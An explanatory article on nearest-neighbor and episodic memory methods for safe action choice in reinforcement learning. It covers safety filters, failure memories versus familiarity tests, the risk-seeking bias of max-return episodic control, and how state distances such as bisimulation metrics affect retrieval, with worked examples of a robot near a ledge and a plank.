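# Nearest-neighbor and episodic memory methods for choosing safe actions

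## How a memory of past outcomes can guide action

Nearest-neighbor and episodic memory methods let a machine judge an action by what happened in similar situations before. The machine keeps a memory, which some papers call a case base, of past situations, the actions taken in them and what followed. In a new situation, it finds the closest entries and uses their outcomes as a forecast. The idea comes from statistics, where Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the nearest-neighbor rule in 1951. Robots and other automated systems can use it both to pursue rewards and to avoid bad outcomes.

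Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot's control program. At each step it observes a state, which is a description of its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single attempt to cross a room. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends, usually with later rewards counting for less: R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a third reward of −100 lowers the return by 81.

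*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a running system and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it fails the check. In a memory-based filter, the memory lookup serves as the monitor.

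### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a small robot drives toward a ledge. Its state consists of two numbers, its distance from the edge in meters and its speed in meters per second. Its memory holds six times the robot chose "drive forward". The robot is now 0.4 m from the edge, moving at 0.4 m/s, and its policy proposes to drive forward again.

| Meters to edge | Speed (m/s) | What followed | Distance from (0.4, 0.4) |
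|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | fell | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | fell | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | safe | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | fell | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | safe | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | safe | 0.89 |

The distances are Euclidean (straight-line). For the entry (0.2, 0.5), the coordinates differ by 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. The k-nearest-neighbor rule takes the k closest entries and averages their outcomes. If a fall is scored as 1 and a safe drive as 0, this average is the estimated risk of a fall. With k = 3, the neighbors are two falls and one safe drive, so the estimate is 2/3. With k = 1, only the fall at distance 0.10 counts, so the estimate is 1.

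A filter that blocks any action with a risk above 0.7 would therefore stop the robot when k = 1 but let it proceed when k = 3, even though the robot and its memory are the same. The filter's designer has to choose what to store, how to measure distance, which entries to retrieve, how to combine their outcomes, and how the agent should use the result.

### Five choices

An entry needs at least a state, an action and an outcome. The outcome can be a plain label such as "fell", or it can be a return. A robot already in the air can no longer prevent the accident, so a useful entry describes the moments before it. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, works with simulated walking robots and keeps the last several steps of every episode that ends in a fall or collision. Park, Racca and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, built a memory for a simulated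 robot that moves through crowds. They look for the steps whose outcomes most surprised the agent, for better or worse, keep the top 5%, and store the situation from six steps earlier. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the general point with a drone that is flying too fast toward an obstacle to avoid it. The drone has not crashed yet, but it is already unsafe. Similarly, the robot at (0.6, 0.9) in the ledge memory still had more than half a meter of floor, and the label "fell" describes what happened afterward.

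Distance is easy to compute when the state is two numbers, although the formula treats a difference of 0.1 m as equal to one of 0.1 m/s without a physical reason. A camera image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 numbers, and two images of the same corridor under different lighting may differ in nearly all of them. Designers therefore usually measure distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a function, usually a neural network, computes from each situation. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) reduced such images to 64 numbers. Some systems also learn the distance itself from the outcomes, which has its own difficulties.

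Retrieval can take a fixed number of neighbors, k, or everything within a fixed radius. Neighbors are needed because exact repeats are rare outside simple games. In the three-dimensional mazes that Blundell and colleagues used, fewer than 0.1% of lookups found an exact match. They averaged the outcomes of 50 neighbors there and 11 in Atari games. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses k = 1, on the grounds that an embedding enriched by a language model already puts functionally similar states together, so more neighbors would mostly add misleading matches. A larger k reduces the effect of chance outcomes but also blurs the boundary between safe and dangerous. In the ledge example, k = 6 gives every query a risk of 1/2 because it always averages the whole memory.

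Choosing a radius involves a similar trade-off. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Miao found that a radius of 0.01 in the embedding space retrieved so few failures that early learning slowed, while 0.50 made the robot overcautious and lowered the best return it reached. A radius of 0.03 worked. These values do not carry over between systems because each embedding has its own scale.

Averaging is only one way to combine the retrieved outcomes. Weighting each of the three neighbors at the ledge by one over its distance, so that nearer ones count more, gives a risk of about 0.76 instead of 0.67. Taking the worst outcome among the three gives 1. Miao leans toward the worst case and keeps only the retrieved failures with the lowest returns. In his tests, this made the robot less cautious than using every match did. A robot that steers away from only the few worst failures has more actions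 to choose from than one that steers away from all of them.

The simplest way to act on the estimated risk is to compare it with a threshold and, if the risk is higher, hand control to a fallback, which can be a trusted controller, a safe maneuver or a human helper. For the robot at the ledge, the fallback might be to brake. Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of switching can make a machine jerk back and forth when its policy repeatedly proposes actions that move it toward the boundary. They describe an alternative that chooses the permissible action closest to the proposed one, which might mean driving forward more slowly. Other designs never block actions. Miao's method draws 5 or 10 candidate actions from the policy and picks the one that scores best on distance from past failures and on predicted risk. Park and colleagues blend the five most similar memories into one list of numbers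 and feed it to the policy network, which learns how to use it. This approach is flexible, but it no longer guarantees that a remembered disaster will change the action.

### When nothing similar is on record

The plain k-nearest-neighbor rule always returns an answer. If the robot is 3 m from the edge and moving at 0.5 m/s, the three nearest entries are two safe drives and a fall, all at least 1.8 away. The rule estimates the risk as 1/3 without indicating that none of these entries is relevant. Limiting the search to a radius of 0.3 reveals the problem because it finds no entries, but the designer must then decide what an empty result means.

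An agent with a failure memory stores situations that ended badly and avoids similar ones, so it treats unfamiliar situations as safe. An agent that uses a familiarity test instead stores normal or safe experience and treats a situation as risky when it is too far from everything stored. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) gives a clear example of this test. Its agent starts with cases copied from a safe but mediocre controller. A state has risk 0 if the nearest case lies within a threshold distance and risk 1 otherwise. When the risk is 1, the original controller takes over.

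The ledge memory can be split this way, with the three falls in a failure memory, the three safe drives in a familiarity test, and a radius of 0.3 for both. At 3 m from the edge and 0.5 m/s, the failure memory lets the robot drive, while the familiarity test stops it unnecessarily. At 0.9 m from the edge and 2 m/s, with brakes too weak to stop in time, the nearest recorded fall is 1.14 away, so the failure memory lets the robot go over the edge. The familiarity test stops it. The failure memory is more cautious at the original query, (0.4, 0.4). It blocks the robot there, while the familiarity test lets it drive because a safe drive lies only 0.22 away and the test has no record of the two falls that are at least as near.

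The two methods also change differently as they collect data. A failure memory starts out permitting every action and grows stricter with each accident, so it is most dangerous when new, unless someone fills it beforehand with simulated failures or failures from other machines. A familiarity test starts out permitting nothing and loosens with each uneventful day. It is least useful when new, and its later danger comes from cases added to the "normal" collection by mistake.

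### Missed dangers and false alarms

A filter can miss a danger by passing an unsafe action, or raise a false alarm by blocking a safe one. Either error rate means little without the other, because a filter that blocks every action has no missed dangers. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving, but that its buyers may return it. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

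Researchers who test failure monitors on robots often count results by whole episodes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful episodes in which the monitor raised an alarm. In one of its comparisons, a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while another caught 95% with 6%. Even with rates this good, most alarms can be false when failures are rare, because the false-alarm rate applies to the much larger number of successful episodes. If one episode in a hundred fails, then over 1,000 episodes the better monitor catches about 10 failures and interrupts about 30 runs that would have succeeded. Three in four alarms are then false, and an operator who notices this may start to ignore them.

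Changing the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026) puts most weight on the conservative settings for real deployment because a missed failure can leave a robot in a state it cannot recover from. Combining two warning signals allows a similar tradeoff. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one score for unfamiliar observations and another for how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. Requiring both scores to be high cut false alarms sharply and still caught 91% of failures. Requiring only one to be high caught more failures, and caught them sooner, but produced more false alarms.

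Tuning cannot make a filter separate cases that look identical to it. Suppose the ledge robot's speed sensor breaks and its filter can detect only whether the edge is nearer than 0.7 m. All three falls are on the near side, and so is the safe drive at (0.5, 0.2), so no threshold accepts that drive without also accepting the falls. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) groups situations that the filter treats alike into cells and measures the share of safe cases that are in a cell with an unsafe one, which is one in three here. The paper proves that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe cases to avoid accepting any unsafe case from the data. Reducing the share requires a description of the state that separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

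### Why keep memories at all

A neural network trained on the same six drives would also produce a risk estimate, but an explicit memory can use a single bad event at the very next step. *RAMA* (2026) draws the usual distinction between parametric memory, where experience is compressed into a network's weights or internal state, and non-parametric memory, where the system stores individual experiences and retrieves them later. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed that weights change too slowly to hold any single experience, and that agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play to master an arcade game. This is a serious drawback for safety, because a system should not need many accidents to learn how to avoid them. Park and colleagues add that rare collisions have little effect in ordinary training because uneventful steps far outnumber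 them, whereas a stored collision stays intact for as long as its entry is kept.

People can also read the entries and correct them. Suppose an engineer finds that a tether was holding the robot back during the safe drive at (0.5, 0.2), so she deletes that entry. The third neighbor of (0.4, 0.4) is now the fall at (0.6, 0.9), and the estimated risk rises from 2/3 to 1 with no retraining. For the same reason, one wrong entry can badly distort the estimate. In the system of Park and colleagues, a supervisor can mark a stored moment +1 or −1 by hand. *MemRL* (2026) applies the approach to language-model agents, which improve by revising the values attached to their memories while the model's weights stay fixed. About 12% of its highest-valued memories record failures, presumably because a near miss can teach something that a success does not.

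In the crowd simulations of Park and colleagues, the robot reached its goal in 76.2% of episodes without a memory and 81.3% with one. The network with a memory still reached 79.6% when the researchers blanked out what it retrieved, so two thirds of the gain came from the changed training and only one third from lookups. The memory also made the robot slightly less safe in familiar conditions, where its count of collisions with people rose from 2.67 to 3.33.

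Researchers hope that memories will help most under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those in which the memory was collected. In denser and more erratic simulated crowds, success without a memory fell to 54.0%. A memory collected during training raised it to 56.4%, and one that the robot collected in the new crowds raised it to 60.0%. The figure for collisions with people was 3.24 with the memory from the new crowds, 3.64 with the one from training, and 3.32 with no memory.

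## Choosing actions by remembered returns

Episodic control means choosing the action that led to the highest returns in similar past situations. The idea began as a theory about the brain. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal would act on its memory of a single event when it could use statistics from many. Neuroscientists already had evidence for a planning system, which looks ahead with a model of the world, and a habit system, which learns slowly from repetition. Lengyel and Dayan proposed a third system based in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memories of particular events. Their simulated agent stores the sequence of states and actions that led to a larger reward than it expected. When it meets one of those states again, it repeats the sequence. If several stored sequences fit, it follows the one with the largest reward.

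Their argument for this system is that planning introduces errors. A planner has to compare many branching futures with limited working memory, so its estimates are noisy. With little experience, its options also look nearly equal, so a small error is enough to make it choose the wrong one. Repeating a remembered success requires no such comparison. In simulated decision problems with random outcomes, the episodic agent beat a noisy planner early on, and its lead lasted longer when each action could lead to more possible states. The researchers set the planner's noise by hand, so the simulations don't establish when an animal should switch systems. The episodic agent also soon stopped improving because it relied on single lucky samples.

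### A table of the best returns

Blundell and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm, Model-Free Episodic Control, in 2016. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and each action a it has tried there. At the end of an episode it works backward through its steps, computes the return R that followed each one, and updates the table:

- If the pair (s, a) is new, Q(s, a) ← R.
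- Otherwise, Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R).

Each entry therefore holds the highest return the agent has ever obtained from that action in that state. It can rise but never fall.

The agent looks up the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest value, apart from an occasional random choice. If it has tried an action in exactly this state before, it uses the stored value. Otherwise it averages the values stored for that action in the k nearest states where it was tried. With k = 3, if the stored values are 4, 6 and 8 for "left" and 1, 2 and 12 for "right", the averages are 6 and 5, so the agent goes left.

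The memory for each action held up to a million entries in the Atari games and 100,000 in the mazes. When it was full, the agent deleted the entry it had updated least recently. This saves space, but it is a poor rule for remembering dangers, because an agent that has learned to avoid an action stops updating the entry for it. The record of the danger then gets closer to deletion as the agent updates other entries.

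The method learned quickly. In a maze with apples worth +1 and lemons worth −1, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that A3C, a leading neural-network method of the time, took more than 40 million steps to match. In a harder maze with one apple and three lemons, it reached a positive average score after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C never did. But A3C eventually overtook it in a maze with only apples, and network-based methods overtook it in two of the five Atari games.

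### Learned keys and values that can fall

A fixed embedding, such as the random projection that Blundell and colleagues used in some tests, is not adjusted to preserve the details of an image that matter, and a few pixels may determine whether an action is good. In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) therefore had the agent learn its embedding. A neural network turns each image into a key h, and training adjusts the network so that the values retrieved with its keys predict returns better.

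The agent then retrieves the 50 nearest keys for each action and averages their values, giving neighbor i a weight proportional to

1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001),

where ‖h − hᵢ‖ is the distance between the two keys. A neighbor at a squared distance of 0.01 counts about nine times as much as one at 0.1. The small constant keeps an exact match from receiving infinite weight. The weights also fall slowly enough with distance that no single entry dominates when all the neighbors are far away.

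Neural Episodic Control also dropped the rule of keeping the highest return. It adds up the rewards of the next N = 100 steps and then adds the discounted value of the best action available after them, according to its memory. If T is this total and the key is already in memory, the update is

Q ← Q + α(T − Q),

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the new one. A bad outcome can now lower an entry.

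Pritzel and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Prioritized Replay is a network-based method that trains more often on the most informative experiences.

| Frames of play | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control | Prioritized Replay | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.8% | 16.7% | −2.4% | 0.4% |
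| 10 million | 45.4% | 54.6% | 22.4% | 3.6% |
| 40 million | 61.9% | 83.3% | 89.0% | 18.4% |

At 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, Prioritized Replay was performing best. The memory method did better early in learning, which is also when a physical robot would have the most accidents.

### The plank and the detour

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a plank or by a detour. On the plank, the agent gets +10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it falls and gets −100. The plank's mean return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The detour always returns +5, so it is the better choice.

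An agent that keeps the highest return will choose the plank. After one successful crossing, its table holds +10 for the plank and +5 for the detour. A later fall doesn't change the plank's entry, because max(10, −100) is still 10. Over 1,000 trips the agent can expect about 100 falls and a total return of −1,000, while the detour would have earned it +5,000. If the first crossing ends in a fall, the entry starts at −100 and the agent takes the detour. But random exploration will eventually send it over the plank again, and the first success will permanently replace the −100 with +10.

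Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that their update does not suit stochastic environments, where the same action can have different results, and that it would make an agent strongly risk-seeking there. They also tried storing each return without taking the maximum, but this did worse in preliminary experiments because their games were deterministic. In a deterministic game, a low return after a good move means the agent made a mistake later, so it is right to ignore that return, whereas on the plank a low return is evidence about the plank itself.

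Averaging over neighbors does not solve the problem, because each neighbor's entry keeps only the highest return. Suppose the agent has crossed once from each of 11 nearby starting points. The expected average of the 11 entries is −1, which is the true expected return. After two crossings from each point, an entry is +10 unless both crossings failed, which has a probability of 1%. The expected average rises to 8.9, so more experience has made the estimate worse.

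*Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which an agent chooses between a certain +10 and an even chance of +20 or −10. Episodic control records the gamble as +20 and keeps taking it. Yang and colleagues suspect the same thing happened in a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, where touching an enemy is fatal. An agent that once survived a long time by luck would keep copying that run.

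Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, added noise to three standard control problems. In the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart, Model-Free Episodic Control learned quickly but never solved the task. In the two harder problems, both it and Neural Episodic Control failed to learn. Neural Episodic Control's value estimates can decrease, so overestimated returns are only part of the problem. In one version of the test, the agent observed its previous state instead of its new one half the time. Such an agent stores outcomes under the wrong states, and averaging those outcomes does not correct the error.

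### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to average the remembered returns. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) argues that a learner in a stochastic environment must average somewhere, and that methods that don't may start well but soon settle for poor choices. If f of n crossings have ended in a fall, the average return from the plank is 10 − 110f/n. That is less than the detour's +5 once more than one crossing in 22 has failed.

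However, the agent has to fall before its average can reflect the danger. On average the first fall comes on the tenth crossing, and the stored value stays at +10 until then. Even after 50 crossings, there is an 11% chance that two or fewer were falls, which would make the plank look better than the detour. In a running average like the one in Neural Episodic Control, the effect of a fall can also fade quickly. With α = 0.5, a fall lowers the entry from 10 to −45, but four successes bring it back above 5.

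Le and colleagues use each new return to update several neighboring entries, moving each stored value part of the way toward that return. When they added random noise to the rewards, the stored value settled at the true mean, while the rule of keeping the highest return overestimated it. Some of their agent's lookups, chosen at random, still optimistically take the best neighbor's value instead of an average. The agent also needs a neural network alongside the memory, and it has so many settings that the researchers could not tune them all. They warn that the method does not guarantee safe exploration and that a self-driving car learning this way could cause accidents.

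Yang and colleagues keep the optimistic table but use it less over time. Their agent follows the table in 90% of episodes at first, and this share falls toward 10% as a conventional learner takes over. On a windy grid with a trap, the combination learned faster than the conventional learner alone and ended with better results than the table alone. This order is unfortunate for safety because the agent takes the most risks when it knows least. In Asterix, the data collected using the table also made the conventional learner worse.

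Other work corrects the overestimates of neural networks. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) uses returns the agent actually received to lower a network's inflated predictions. *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes maxima over remembered paths, including combinations the agent never followed from start to finish, and uses a pair of networks to limit the resulting overestimate. Both methods aim to estimate the mean return accurately, but an action with a high mean return can still be dangerous. If the plank failed only 3% of the time, its mean return would be 6.7, and an agent with perfect estimates would cross it.

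If a designer considers that unacceptable, the memory has to store more than the mean return. One option is to store the standard deviation too and subtract it from the mean. For the 3% plank, the standard deviation is about 19, which gives a score of about −12, so the agent takes the detour. But the standard deviation is zero until the first fall, and subtracting it penalizes unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones. An action that returns +5 nine times in ten and +100 otherwise is never worse than the detour, yet its score is −14.

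Storing the worst return avoids that mistake, but the table's entries can then only decrease. A plank that fails once in a thousand crossings has a mean return of 9.89, but the agent will refuse it forever after one accident or one faulty sensor reading. Once every action has failed at least once, the entries may all be −100, and the agent can no longer use them to rank actions. A separate failure memory would record the falls, so the table could rank actions by their usual returns.

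None of these rules protects an agent that has no falls on record. To protect it, the designer has to assume the worst about actions with little evidence, for example by starting the plank's record with one imaginary fall. The plank then needs 22 clean crossings before its average exceeds 5. The agent won't make these crossings itself, so they have to come from simulation or someone else's experience. Until they are recorded, the agent gives up 5 points on every trip if the plank is perfectly safe. Even 22 clean crossings are weak evidence of safety, since the original plank would produce 22 in a row about 10% of the time.

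### Memories written in language

*Agentic Episodic Control* brought language models into this line of work in 2025. A language model describes the current state in words, adding task-relevant details, and a text encoder turns the description into an embedding. For each state, the memory stores the action with the highest return so far, along with that return. A second prompt asks the language model whether the current choice is critical. If it is, the agent copies the action from the single nearest entry. When a critical choice has no matching entry in memory, the agent acts at random.

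The researchers tested the system on tasks in simulated rooms described in text. After 70,000 frames, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at a task called UnlockLocal, compared with 1% for the best competing method. On an easier navigation task, it succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 91% for a language model trained directly by reinforcement learning. Consulting the memory at every step lowered success. In a separate test on 300 states, the nearest neighbor had the same best action more than 95% of the time. This supports using k = 1, though up to one lookup in 20 could still return a wrong match. The language model also slows each decision, which the researchers see as an obstacle to fast real-time control.

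Better descriptions do not help with the plank, because the system overwrites an entry only when a new return is higher, and with one neighbor it does no averaging. After one success, the system would choose the plank, and its memory would hold no record of any fall.

Some newer language-model agents both raise and lower the values they store, as MemRL does. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a survey, describes a group of systems that update an estimate of each memory's usefulness and use it to decide which memories to keep and retrieve. A bad result can therefore lower a memory's estimate, but the system may also delete the record of a rare accident if the agent seldom finds it useful.

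### Decisions with named precedents

A memory can also let people check why an agent acted as it did. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) built a controller that supports every decision with a few past cases. It learns offline, from existing records, without trying actions of its own.

For each candidate action, the controller looks for a small set of recorded examples whose embeddings surround the candidate's. It writes the candidate's embedding as a weighted mix of theirs, with weights that add up to 1, and predicts the outcome as the same mix of their outcomes. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and two examples at 0 and 1 had outcomes of −10 and +10. A candidate at 0.3 is 70% the first example and 30% the second, so its predicted outcome is −4. A candidate at 1.5 lies outside the examples, at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest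 mix. The controller discards the candidates with the largest distances and picks the remaining one with the best predicted outcome.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, using records from two machines, one with its controls reversed. With 100,000 recorded steps, the controller scored −1.4, where 0 is close to perfect. Ordinary k-nearest-neighbor control scored −849, and a planner built on a neural network scored −1.5. The distance check was essential. With 300,000 steps, the controller scored −1.25 when it chose among only the closest half of the candidate actions, −503 when it chose among 90% of them, and −853 when it chose among them all.

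They also used records of more than 6,000 hospital patients to predict whether doctors would give oxygen therapy. Their method was about as accurate as a neural network. For an unusual patient, the supporting cases might include some who received oxygen and some who did not, so a doctor can see that the precedents conflict. The patient's plain nearest neighbors may all have received the same treatment, which would hide this conflict. The test measured agreement with the doctors' decisions, so it doesn't show whether following the recommendations would have helped patients.

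As with the ledge memory, editing the records changes what the controller does. In a maze with two routes, the researchers varied how often one expert's demonstrations appeared in the data. The controller took the upper gate in 76 of 100 runs when those demonstrations appeared four times as often as usual, and in 17 when they appeared a quarter as often. The success rate stayed high throughout. The method can be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly, because finding the supporting examples for 100 candidate actions can take several seconds at each step.

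An audit can find only what the memory has kept. An engineer who used a table of highest returns to investigate a fall from the plank would find one successful crossing, with a return of +10, and no record of a fall. Sun and colleagues use the full set of records, and they allow the stored outcome to be a measure of risk instead of a return.

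## How the distance between two states is defined

The distance between states determines which records a memory retrieves, so a poorly chosen distance can lead to bad actions even when the records are accurate. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, for which the color of the buildings should not matter but the positions and speeds of other vehicles should matter a lot. They want nearby states to have similar values, even if the original images look nothing alike. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that, under a given distance, one quantity can change smoothly between neighbors while another changes abruptly. A distance that works for predicting returns may therefore fail for predicting accidents.

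### Raw variables and their units

The Euclidean distance between two states is zero when all their variables match. Otherwise, the units affect how much each difference counts. Suppose the ledge robot is 0.9 m from the edge and moving at 0.9 m/s. The table compares this state with the six entries in its memory, measuring the distance to the edge first in meters and then in centimeters. The last column instead uses the time the robot would take to reach the edge at its current speed.

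| Entry (m, m/s) | What followed | Distance, using meters | Distance, using centimeters | Difference in time to edge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.9) | fell | 0.30 | 30.0 | 0.33 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | safe | 0.32 | 30.0 | 0.50 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | safe | 0.41 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | fell | 0.78 | 60.0 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | fell | 0.81 | 70.0 | 0.60 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | safe | 0.81 | 40.0 | 1.50 |

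When position is measured in meters, the nearest entry is a fall. Switching to centimeters makes the nearest entry a safe drive at little more than half the speed, because position differences of 10 or more now far outweigh a speed difference of 0.4. With k = 1, the change of units lowers the estimated risk from 1 to 0, although nothing about the robot has changed.

The usual fix is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the memory, so that the choice of units doesn't affect the distance. But how much a variable varies is a poor guide to how much it matters. If the designer also stores ten readings such as battery temperature, ten of the twelve terms in the distance are irrelevant to the ledge.

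Time to the edge works better here because it combines distance and speed in a way that matters for falling. All three falls happened with less than 0.8 seconds left, and all three safe drives had at least 1.5 seconds. But time to the edge doesn't account for stopping distance. A robot 2 m away moving at 2 m/s and one 0.4 m away moving at 0.4 m/s would both reach the edge in one second, but with the same brakes, the faster one needs 25 times the distance to stop.

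### From pixels to embeddings

For camera images, nobody can write down such a formula by hand. Blundell and colleagues used a random projection, which multiplies an image's 7,056 pixel values by a fixed table of random numbers to get 64 new ones. They did this to save space, since the raw frames would have filled more than 300 gigabytes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the projection roughly preserves the relative pixel-by-pixel distances between images.

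Blundell and colleagues expected this distance to be good enough when small changes in the image go with small changes in return, and to mislead when lighting, textures or scrolling backgrounds change a lot without affecting the return. For example, dimming the light in a corridor can change the image more than a hole in the floor does. Suppose the image has 7,056 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If the light dims and every pixel drops by 5, the distance from the original image is √7,056 × 5 = 420. If a hole appears in the floor and changes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 each, the distance is only √9 × 100 = 300.

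Blundell and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. They trained it on a million frames of random play. The choice of embedding made no notable difference in four of their five Atari games, but the autoencoder did worse in Frostbite, possibly because random play never gets far into that game. Pritzel and colleagues point out that an autoencoder also encodes irrelevant details such as the score display. Leaving out relevant details is more dangerous. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a compressed representation can map physically different states to the same point, and that training for reconstruction does not necessarily preserve what matters for safety. The hole above covers 9 of 7,056 pixels, so an autoencoder can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

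Training an embedding to predict returns, as in Neural Episodic Control, favors preserving the information in those nine pixels if they affect the score. Under this kind of distance, two states are the same if each action has the same expected return in both.

Two states can have the same mean returns without being equally safe. Suppose "forward" leads onto the plank from one state and onto the detour from another. If the plank fails once in 22 crossings, both choices have a mean return of 5, and nothing in training pushes the two states apart in the embedding. A failure memory built on this embedding could then retrieve falls from the plank when the robot is about to take the detour. Worse, it could retrieve safe detours when the robot is about to step onto the plank.

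### Comparing consequences

Bisimulation compares states by what can happen next. The idea comes from computer science, where two processes are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other. For a learning agent, this originally meant a yes-or-no test that required exactly equal rewards and probabilities. Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the test with a distance in 2004:

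d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference between the immediate rewards for taking action a in states s and t. P(·|s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The distance between any two states here is their bisimulation distance. The discount γ gives later differences less weight, and the maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most.

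The definition is circular because d appears inside W. One can compute d by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Because γ is below 1, the distances converge to a single solution.

Suppose a robot can turn back or drive on from two doorways, A and B. Turning back earns 1 and ends the episode at either doorway. Driving on earns nothing at first. From A it always leads to solid floor, but from B it leads to solid floor with probability 0.9 and into a pit with probability 0.1. Reaching the floor ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the pit ends it with −100, so the floor and the pit are 100 apart. With γ = 0.9:

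- For turning back, the rewards and outcomes match, so the difference is 0.
- For driving on, the immediate rewards match. Turning A's probabilities into B's means moving 0.1 from the floor to the pit, at a cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The difference is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The maximum is 9, so d(A, B) = 9. Differences in wall color or lighting would not increase this distance, as long as they affect neither rewards nor what happens next.

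*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the main guarantee that the best achievable returns from two states never differ by more than their bisimulation distance. However, two states with equal best returns can still be far apart. The doorways are 9 apart, but the best choice at both is to turn back for a return of 1, so a distance based only on best returns would not account for the pit.

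Some evidence suggests that this kind of distance picks out the physical situation in cluttered images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, grouped images from simulated robots with varying backgrounds and viewpoints. During training, groups based on an approximate bisimulation distance increasingly matched the robots' true physical states, while groups from a method that ignored rewards hardly improved.

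### Actions the policy never takes

Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as motor torque. Many researchers also consider it too pessimistic, because one terrible action can separate two states that are otherwise alike. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a version tied to one policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|t))

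R_π and P_π are the average reward and the next-state probabilities when the agent follows π. Most later methods build on this version.

If the policy always turns back at a doorway, both doorways give a reward of 1 and the same ending, so d_π(A, B) = 0 and the pit has no effect on the distance. If the policy instead drives on one time in a hundred, the probability of reaching the pit from B is 0.001, and the distance is 0.9 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.09, a hundredth of the original 9.

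A distance of zero is correct for predicting how much reward this policy will get, but it is dangerous for a safety filter, which matters most when the agent proposes something unusual. If the agent proposes to drive on at B, a lookup based on d_π may return safe drives from A as perfect matches. The original version's pessimism, which makes it unattractive for learning, is useful for a safety filter.

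### Collapse, explosion and a new formula

In practice, a neural network learns an embedding whose distances approximate d_π. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed two ways this can fail. They proved that no two states can be farther apart than

(largest difference in average reward under π) / (1 − γ).

If the agent has received the same reward everywhere so far, the largest difference between rewards is 0, so every distance must also be 0. The embedding collapses all states to a single point, and a nearest-neighbor lookup would have to choose among its entries arbitrarily. This is likely early in training when rewards are sparse, meaning almost all are zero. Penalties for rare accidents are also sparse.

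The embedding can also grow without bound. The method estimates W using a learned model that predicts the next embedding. If the predictions fall outside the range of the real embeddings, the target distances grow, the network stretches the embedding to match them, and the next predictions fall even farther out.

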